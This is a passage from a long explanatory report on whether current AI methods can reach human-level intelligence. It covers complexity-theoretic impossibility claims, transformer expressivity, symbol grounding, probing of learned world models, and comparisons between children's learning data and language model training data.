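Ord's model is more realistic than the token formula because it counts only the failures that an agent doesn't recover from. In his model, exponential decay need not stop progress, because every horizon doubles each time developers halve the failure rate. LeCun's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that error rates cannot keep falling, which doesn't follow from the formula.

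### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that building human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

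They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real developer. She has error-free examples of human behaviour, can use any present or future learning method, and knows that a suitable program exists. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with a behaviour $b$. Out of all possible behaviours $B$, a smaller set $B_s$ counts as human-like in situation $s$. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed limit $K$, for which

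$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of pure guessing. The program only has to beat that rate by a small margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Her method can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that pair a string $x$ with a single bit $y$, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can tell which is true, given standard assumptions in the field. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

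1. Suppose that an efficient method $M$ solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give $M$ the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behaviour.
3. Run $M$ many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so $M$ cannot exist.

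Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The first step assumes only that $M$ can learn human behaviour, but in the second, $M$ receives examples from any source that an efficient program can generate. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on these examples, so the proof works only if $M$ can learn from every such source. The proof therefore rules out a universal learner, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable.

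Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Its mathematics is not specific to human behaviour, so one could substitute the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and "prove" that machines cannot learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is a trivial task.

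Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar. A method whose built-in assumptions suit this structure might succeed where a universal learner fails, as convolutional networks did with pictures. Children are a difficult case for the theorem because they come to behave like people after a few years of experience. A defender of the theorem can answer that evolution did the hard part by supplying the brain children start with. The difficulty would then be finding a good starting point. Guerzhoy grants that engineers might never find one, but nobody has proved that they can't.

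Another defence is that some human behaviour really is unlearnable. People can encrypt a message with pen and paper, and no learner can predict the result without the key. But this hardly counts as falling short of human intelligence, because other people can't predict it either. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning models cope with complex sources by using probabilities that a computer can calculate efficiently. A language model can't guess a stranger's password, but it can learn where passwords appear and spread probability over the possible characters.

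Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real problem is at least as hard as their idealised version. As Guerzhoy points out, this follows only if none of their simplifications made the problem harder, and allowing examples from any source may have done so. The theorem also describes how the required resources grow as situations get longer, but it doesn't specify a length at which learning becomes infeasible. People only deal with situations of limited length.

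Van Rooij and colleagues already allow for approximation, since Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance. Their result therefore isn't answered by the common reply that approximate solutions to hard problems can be good enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, gives the example of chess, where provably perfect play would require an impossibly long search, yet programs play very well by approximation. The important objection is Guerzhoy's, about the source of the examples, though he does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently.

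### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Proofs about the transformer itself are more solid. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes tokens in parallel within each one. However long the input is, this limits the transformer to a fixed number of sequential steps, where each step depends on the result of the one before. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that simple circuits of fixed depth can imitate any such network, provided that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Each component of these circuits counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

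Suppose someone swaps pairs among five cups $n$ times, and a transformer has to give the cups' final order. Most complexity theorists believe this problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for every $n$, whatever its weights.

Written intermediate steps remove this limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it only has to read the latest order and make one change. Every new token goes through all the layers again, so the chain of dependent calculations gets longer as the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal later studied slightly generalised transformers that write such steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$, these transformers can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in $n$, they can solve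 exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the steps add little.

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them. They also assume that the model has enough room to write and carries out every step correctly. Written reasoning therefore removes a limit on depth but lets errors compound, so the ability to notice mistakes matters more. Since current systems routinely write long reasoning, the limit on a single pass is weak evidence about what the whole system can do.

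### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis rather than a theorem, which they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. LLMs learn mostly from material in which people have already turned experience into concepts such as force and causality. According to the hypothesis, systems trained this way can recombine existing concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. This is based on Lerchner's argument that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because an experiencing agent has to connect symbols with physical reality.

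Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual number of tokens, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think this model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. They are probably right, but no person of that time could have done it alone either. People needed centuries, many intermediate discoveries and instruments such as telescopes. A fairer comparison would let the model make observations, keep its results and build on them.

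Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as an obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, so it is not mainly an argument against AGI. They suggest it might hold individual systems at about human level, while large groups of systems could still go further. It would prevent AGI only if AGI were defined to require the kind of conceptual invention that most people never achieve.

An experiment could refute the hypothesis. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a conceptual advance, such as the introduction of entropy in the 1860s, and give it relevant measurements. If the model introduced a quantity absent from its training text and used it to predict new measurements correctly, then a system trained on human concepts would have formed a new one. If it succeeded only when it could run its own experiments, that would support the weaker claim that recorded data are not enough.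 But it would refute Lerchner's stronger claim about experience, unless the model counts as an experiencing agent.

Such a result would be hard to verify. A few later documents left in the training data could reveal the answer. Critics could also describe almost any new concept as a combination of old ones, so the researchers would have to specify in advance what counts as new. AI systems have begun to prove open mathematical conjectures, but a proof that uses only existing concepts would not refute the hypothesis.

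*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a more exact argument about the limits of recorded data. If $X$ and $Y$ tend to occur together, $X$ may cause $Y$, $Y$ may cause $X$, or something else may cause both. All three can produce identical observations, but they don't all predict the same result when someone changes $X$ deliberately. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. No formula that uses only the observations can be right in every case, because it would have to give different answers to the same input.

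The result is correct, but it applies to passive observations without causal assumptions. Text contains more than that, such as reports of experiments in which people deliberately changed things and explained what happened. Reinforcement learning also lets models learn from their own actions.

Thomas also argues that training changes a network's weights but not its design, so the range of functions it can compute is fixed in advance. In his view, training cannot fix errors that require functions outside that range unless engineers change something, such as the context length or the external memory. But a fixed range can be very wide, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps could in principle carry out any efficient computation. Thomas would need to show that human-level thinking falls outside that range.

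### Gödel and the Chinese Room

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) concludes that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". Bui draws on two older philosophical arguments, but in the appendices argues against one and offers a possible answer to the other.

John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought cannot be a computer program. They relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and has rules a program could check leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas and Penrose claimed that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true. Critics usually reply that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and they have no general way to know that. The argument would also rule out every computer program, so it gives no reason to prefer another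 kind of AI to neural networks.

In John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces perfect answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Since he assumes the answers are perfect, his argument cannot show that a program's performance has a limit.

Bui adds that neural networks are static and cannot restructure themselves. But to support a claim about networks of every size, Bui would have to define the missing structure exactly, then prove that no such network can have it and that AGI requires it. Bui describes the case as conceptual, which is not enough for so broad a conclusion.

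### What a proof could settle

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit involved: no program could do a task, no program could do it in a reasonable time, no method could learn it from data, or the network cannot represent the solution. Another group of arguments is based on an alleged category error. The kind of limit affects which remedies might work. Written steps or a new design may help if a network can't represent a solution in one pass, but a new design would not help if no program could do the task at all. In that case, a human brain could not do it either if thinking is a form of computation.

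A proof needs exact definitions of the task, the systems it covers and the resources they may use. It can settle narrow questions, such as whether a particular design can solve a particular problem in a given number of steps. "Nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do" has no such definition, so nobody can yet prove that these tasks include problems a given design cannot solve within its limits. A theorem about a bare transformer also may not apply once engineers add memory, tools or another stage of training.

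Results about what transformers could compute in principle also cannot show that AGI is close, because training may never find the right weights. Guerzhoy points out that no learning method is best for every conceivable problem. Whether a particular method works depends on how well its built-in assumptions fit the world it learns from, and judging that fit requires evidence about the world as well as mathematics.

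## What language models learn about the physical world from text and images

A learning method can learn only what its data contain, and most of the data used to train LLMs are words. Someone who had read about lemons for years without seeing or tasting one would know a great deal about them but still lack something. Philosophers disagree about whether this reader would lack the meaning of the word "lemon" or only some facts about lemons. The second possibility is easier to test.

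### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word would only lead to more words, and the learner would never find out what any of them referred to. Harnad called the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that some words must connect to things directly, through the senses, and that other words can then build on these. A child who recognises horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a single sentence. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise things, so his objection was only to learning from symbols alone.

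He returned to the problem in *Language writ large*, an article built around a dialogue with ChatGPT. He argues that LLMs completely lack this connection to the senses, and that their answers may be coherent anyway because language at a large scale has its own constraints.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts B off and answers in B's place. It passes for B in small talk. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with only some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

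Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail when a conversation turned to something new. In their example, an octopus that has learned language only from two people's messages can't help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear. Current chatbots do give sensible advice about bears, which is less surprising given that they have learned from trillions of tokens. Bender and Koller also defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker wants to convey, which usually involves things outside language. Under this definition, a system that receives only words can't learn meaning, so good answers can't prove them wrong. They limited the argument to training on text alone, and developers now train the leading models on images as well.

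Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. The meaning of "aunt", for example, depends on how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child". An LLM could reproduce these relations from text alone, but researchers would have to examine its internal states to find out whether it does. The reply is weaker for "lemon", since knowing what a lemon is seems to include being able to recognise one.

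Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accepted in 2023 that words need a link to things, but denied that the link has to come through a system's own senses. On their account, an internal state is about lemons if it carries information about lemons and training preserved it for that reason. Text carries such information because its writers had contact with the world, and people who rate a model's answers tend to reward true statements. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a camera or a body would not guarantee the link either.

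Researchers disagree about whether Helen Keller's case shows that language can make up for missing senses. Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and became a successful author. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued from cases like hers that language can compensate. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev reply in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* that her education depended on the senses she still had, such as touch. They also describe four students from a Soviet school for the deaf-blind who graduated from Moscow State University. The official account was that all four had been deaf and blind from birth, but they had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak, and each still had some sight or hearing. These cases show that a person can do without much of the usual sensory input, but not that language alone is enough, because everyone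 involved had a body and a sense of touch.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing what a system learns with and without contact with the world, which researchers can do without settling the philosophical debate about grounding. If they can't measure a difference, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the abilities in question.

### How researchers read a network's internal state

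The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that reads a fact from a layer's list of numbers, $h$. Researchers choose some fact $y$ about each input, such as the latitude of a city that a text mentions, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

as close to $y$ as possible. They then test the formula on new inputs. A common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

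where $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit $h$ and check how the output changes, as the Anthropic team did when it replaced Claude's concept of Spanish with French. They also run the probe on an untrained network to check whether the probe has learned to compute the information itself.

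In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between text-only models' internal states for colour words with distances in a colour space designed to match human vision. The two sets of distances matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Text therefore contains some information about which colours look alike. The models were small by today's standards, so text may be able to teach more than the study found.

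Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. After 20 million random games, about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. A probe of its internal state could read the contents of each square with an error of about 2%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. When the researchers edited that state to turn over a disc, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. It had therefore built an internal description of the board and used it to choose moves.

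### A street map learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the same idea from Othello's 64 squares to Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes, each with a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under varied traffic, and some from random walks.

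All the networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and probes usually found the right current intersection. But predicting a legal turn is a weak test, since many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues also tested pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both routes, but the networks often didn't. They then reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the problem.

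When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. When they replaced 10%, it fell below one in ten. The network trained on random routes did much better. It still produced valid routes about half the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turns it had ranked lowest.

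Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and concluded instead that the one trained on random routes had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position. In one test, they changed the stored position to another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

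Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the way the network stores the map. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions hold most of the variation, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a similar one can exceed it, and the network produces a turn that is legal there but not at the current intersection. This happened mostly after 60 or more moves with the destination still far away, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout the test, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

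Their analysis doesn't rescue the other two networks, as the table shows.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, varied traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the same continuations after two routes to one place (Vafa and colleagues) | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Intersections that the internal state identifies at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
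| Streets that a probe recovers from the internal state (Beckmann and colleagues) | 24% | 12% | 89% |

The type of training data made a large difference. Random routes constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes rarely do. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where Li's network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. A model trained on expert behaviour may therefore learn to imitate experts without learning much about how the place or game works. Much of the text that LLMs learn from resembles expert data, because writers usually leave out their failed attempts.

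### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to other objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

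The researchers then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict that force elsewhere. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs few such examples, because the law specifies how force depends on the masses and the distance. The network's predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that summarised them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and in one of them force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked.

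Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three leading LLMs of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. LLMs can recite Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026.

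*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the specially trained network had failed. One cause was that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned which positions were close together. A probe for the coordinates reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity.

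Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead, with some random noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only the last two. If $\vec{r}_t$ is a planet's position relative to the sun, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass, then for short intervals

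$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. In a network that could use only two positions, a probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. In a network that could use 100, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network with the longer history had learned something like Kepler's method, and it predicted more accurately than the one that had learned Newton's.

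The original failure therefore came partly from how the researchers presented the data, and transformers can represent the law. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for, and a system exploring unknown physics would not have that knowledge. Their setup was also simpler than the original because the sun's mass was fixed. Together, the two studies show that very accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the underlying law, because a different method may predict just as well.

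The network already had the planets' exact coordinates, which is more than vision could provide, so a body or a camera would not have helped here. It lacked anything that would favor Newton's account, such as other problems that the same law would have helped it solve.

### Physical rules in video generators

Training a model on video, which shows objects falling and colliding where text only describes them, does not ensure that it learns general laws of motion. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on up to three million simulated clips of simple shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell. At speeds within the range seen in training, the generators followed the laws of motion closely, and larger models and more data made them more accurate. Outside that range, errors were roughly ten times larger, and larger models and more data helped little.

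The errors suggested that the generators were copying the most similar clips they had seen. A generator trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball move at one of the speeds it had seen. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators matched cases mainly by colour, then by size and speed, and last by shape.

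The generators did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of different combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10%. This supports the optimistic view that a wide enough range of videos would cover most everyday situations. LeCun sees the weaknesses of video generators as a reason to predict compressed descriptions instead of every pixel. Kang and colleagues trained their generators from scratch on artificial clips, so their figures don't measure the commercial video generators of 2026.

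### Sensory and motor features of concepts

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate the things that words refer to, for example on how pleasant they are, how strongly people experience them by smell, or how much people use their hands with them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng et al., 2025) compared such ratings with those of LLMs for about 4,442 concepts. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as emotional tone, less close on sensory features, and least close on motor ones. Models also trained on images gave ratings more similar to people's on features related to vision.

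Comparisons of models with and without images provide some of the most direct evidence that text leaves gaps and that images fill part of them. But these models often differ in other ways, such as size, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to images. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) explains that people learn concepts from both language and direct experience, so people's own ratings don't separate the two sources either. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The model may have learned more from text than it normally used, or the new ratings may have supplied what was missing. In either case, the model improved without having a body, though it needed people's reports of their bodily experience.

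*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice. Each model listed whatever came to mind for each of 293 words, as people had done in an earlier experiment. The researchers then sorted the answers into types, such as sensory experience, emotion and plain word association, and measured whether models and people used the same types for the same words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people compared with each other would score about 0.97. The models gave too many word associations and too few answers about feelings and other internal states. Larger models were not reliably better.

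The gap between models and people was much smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, movement and emotion. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models therefore have much of the relevant information, but their free responses don't include it the way people's do.

It isn't clear how much this matters for general intelligence. The experiment measured similarity to people, and a system could reason correctly about justice without thinking first of how injustice feels. Developers also train chatbots to answer in a particular style, which could explain some of the word associations. The result matters more for tasks that involve anticipating people's spontaneous reactions, such as predicting what will upset someone.

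### Whether the missing part is images, action or a body

Models trained on text most clearly know less than people about how things look, sound and feel, and about how people move when they use them. Even there, the experiments leave open whether text could teach the rest. Images appear to help models learn how things look, but are less obviously useful for learning about movement, because a photograph of someone lifting a box doesn't record the effort.

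Studies of ratings can't show whether having a body would close the motor gap, because none of the models they compared had learned by moving a body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which reported similar gaps in earlier models, suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. To test this, researchers would need two models with the same design and training text, only one of which also learned from a robot's movements.

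Knowledge of physical rules is a separate problem. More sensory detail is not enough to solve it, since the orbit network failed with perfect measurements and the video generators failed with millions of clips. The taxi experiment suggests that action might help, because a learner that tries different things sees the results of unusual choices as well as sensible ones. But the network with the best map took no actions itself and learned from computer-generated records of random routes. Varied records of action can therefore replace acting in a simple, fixed world. The physical world is much larger and changes constantly, and nobody could record every choice in advance, so a system that chooses its own experiments may still learn much faster there.

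## How children learn, and models trained on a child's experience

Most children speak in full sentences well before they start school, after hearing far less language than developers give an LLM. They also experiment by dropping spoons and taking things apart, and they ask what things are called. Some researchers conclude that machines should learn the way children do. That could mean giving a machine similar data, presenting the data in a similar order, or letting the machine act and observe the results, and the evidence differs for each.

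### The case for learning like a child

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He guessed that a child's brain starts with little mechanism and a lot of blank paper. But he didn't think the machine needed a child's body. He expected it to have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and he noted that Helen Keller could learn because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions.

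Richard Held and Alan Hein gave action a much bigger role in learning after a 1963 experiment on ten pairs of kittens. They raised most of the kittens in darkness, then put each pair in a striped, circular chamber for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements swung a small gondola carrying the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens, but not the riding ones, blinked at approaching objects, stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop.

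The experiment is good evidence that kittens have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because Held and Hein didn't test whether the riding kittens could recognise or remember things. The riding kittens also behaved normally after two days of moving freely in the light.

In 2005 Linda Smith and Michael Gasser turned findings about infants into six lessons for AI: use several senses at once, develop gradually, make use of the physical world, explore, learn among other people, and learn a language. Smith later added evidence from cameras and eye-trackers that infants wore on their heads. *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) explains that what infants see changes as they learn to sit, crawl and walk. Their growing bodies therefore supply a series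 of different data sets in a fixed order without anyone having to design it.

### A child's data compared with a language model's

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a level of skill. Children learn language from far less data than LLMs do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child hears by age five at about 50 million. Developers pretrain a large LLM on perhaps 20 to 30 trillion tokens. If a token averages three quarters of a word, that is 300,000 to 450,000 times as many words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LLM, because it also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages.

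LeCun thinks that counting words is misleading because children learn mainly by watching. Dina reports that he was still comparing ChatGPT with a four-year-old in July 2026, and the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* gives his figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 MB a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

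At about 3 bytes per token, the LLM's text comes to

$$(20 \text{ to } 30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ TB}$$

So a small child has taken in at least as many bytes by eye as the LLM has in text. LeCun concludes that more text will never be enough for human-level intelligence. But the child's total depends heavily on the assumed data rate. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, so 2 MB a second works out to one byte per fibre each second. In 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre each second, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest LLMs.

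Most of what we see is nearly the same as what we saw a moment before, so the child's 115 TB of visual data can be compressed. Ordinary compression fits an hour of watchable video into about 1 GB, which would reduce the total to 16 TB. But text also shrinks to about a quarter of its size, so the totals for vision and text stay close. Some redundancy is useful, because a network that learns by predicting missing parts can succeed only if those parts are related to the rest.

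A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much of the stream a child uses. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at Caltech estimated that people process only about 10 bits a second when they act, even in fast tasks such as typing. At that rate, 16,000 hours would come to 72 MB. This probably far understates how much a child learns from, because people also learn from things they don't act on. But the child's total could plausibly be almost anywhere between 72 MB and 115 TB, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether text is enough.

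Children born blind test the argument more directly, because they receive none of this visual data. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described blind children who learned language on a nearly normal schedule, including words about vision. One girl used "look" for exploring with her hands, but understood that other people look with their eyes. Later studies found delays in early vocabulary, often of several months, with wide variation between children. Blind people nevertheless reach ordinary adult intelligence, so the optic nerve's 115 TB can't be necessary for it. But they also hear, touch and move, so LeCun could still be right that text alone is not enough.

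Children with severe motor impairment miss a different part of the usual experience. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles but mostly spares thinking. In 2002 James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that a small group of young children with the disease, who had never walked, did about as well as healthy children at searching for hidden objects, so walking is not essential for this kind of spatial understanding. But these children could still move their eyes, use their hands a little and ask for things, which gave them much more control over their experience than a network that learns from recordings has.

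### Evolution as pretraining

Children do not start from random weights, and arguably evolution has already pretrained them. On this view, a fair count of a child's data would include its ancestors' experience over hundreds of millions of years. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador noted that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt, so a lot of what animals can do doesn't come from their own learning.

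Zador then asked how much the genome could pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, which makes about 750 MB. The brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. It takes about 37 bits to specify one neuron out of $10^{11}$, so a full list of connections would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that genes must encode compact rules for growing and wiring a brain, and he called the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

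By this calculation, "evolution as pretraining" is a loose analogy. The weights of an LLM with 500 billion parameters take up about 1 TB, more than a thousand times the size of the genome, so a child can't inherit anything like a pretrained model's store of facts. A child may inherit something closer to the better network designs and learning rules that AI researchers invent. Sceptics can say that current systems lack whatever makes children efficient learners. Optimists can reply that the missing part must be small, since its description fits into 750 MB along with the instructions for the rest of the body. However, a short description can still be hard to find, as the time evolution took suggests.

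### Learning words from one child's camera

Researchers can test how much can be learned from a child's experience by training a network on recordings of it. Most such studies use SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from three children who wore a head-mounted camera for around two hours a week when they were about 6 to 32 months old.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours from one of these children. They paired what adults said with frames from the video at that moment. One part of their network turned each frame into a list of numbers $v$, and another turned each utterance into a list $u$ of the same length. Training made matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones, by reducing

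$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

together with the same formula with frames and utterances exchanged. Here $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates similar pairs. The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects.

To test it, the researchers gave the network a word and four pictures, as psychologists do with infants. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. When they shuffled the training pairs so that the words no longer matched the pictures, accuracy fell to about chance. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, scored only 66.7% on the same test. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models need less input than they get.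 That may be true of common nouns, but the study didn't cover verbs, grammar or conversation.

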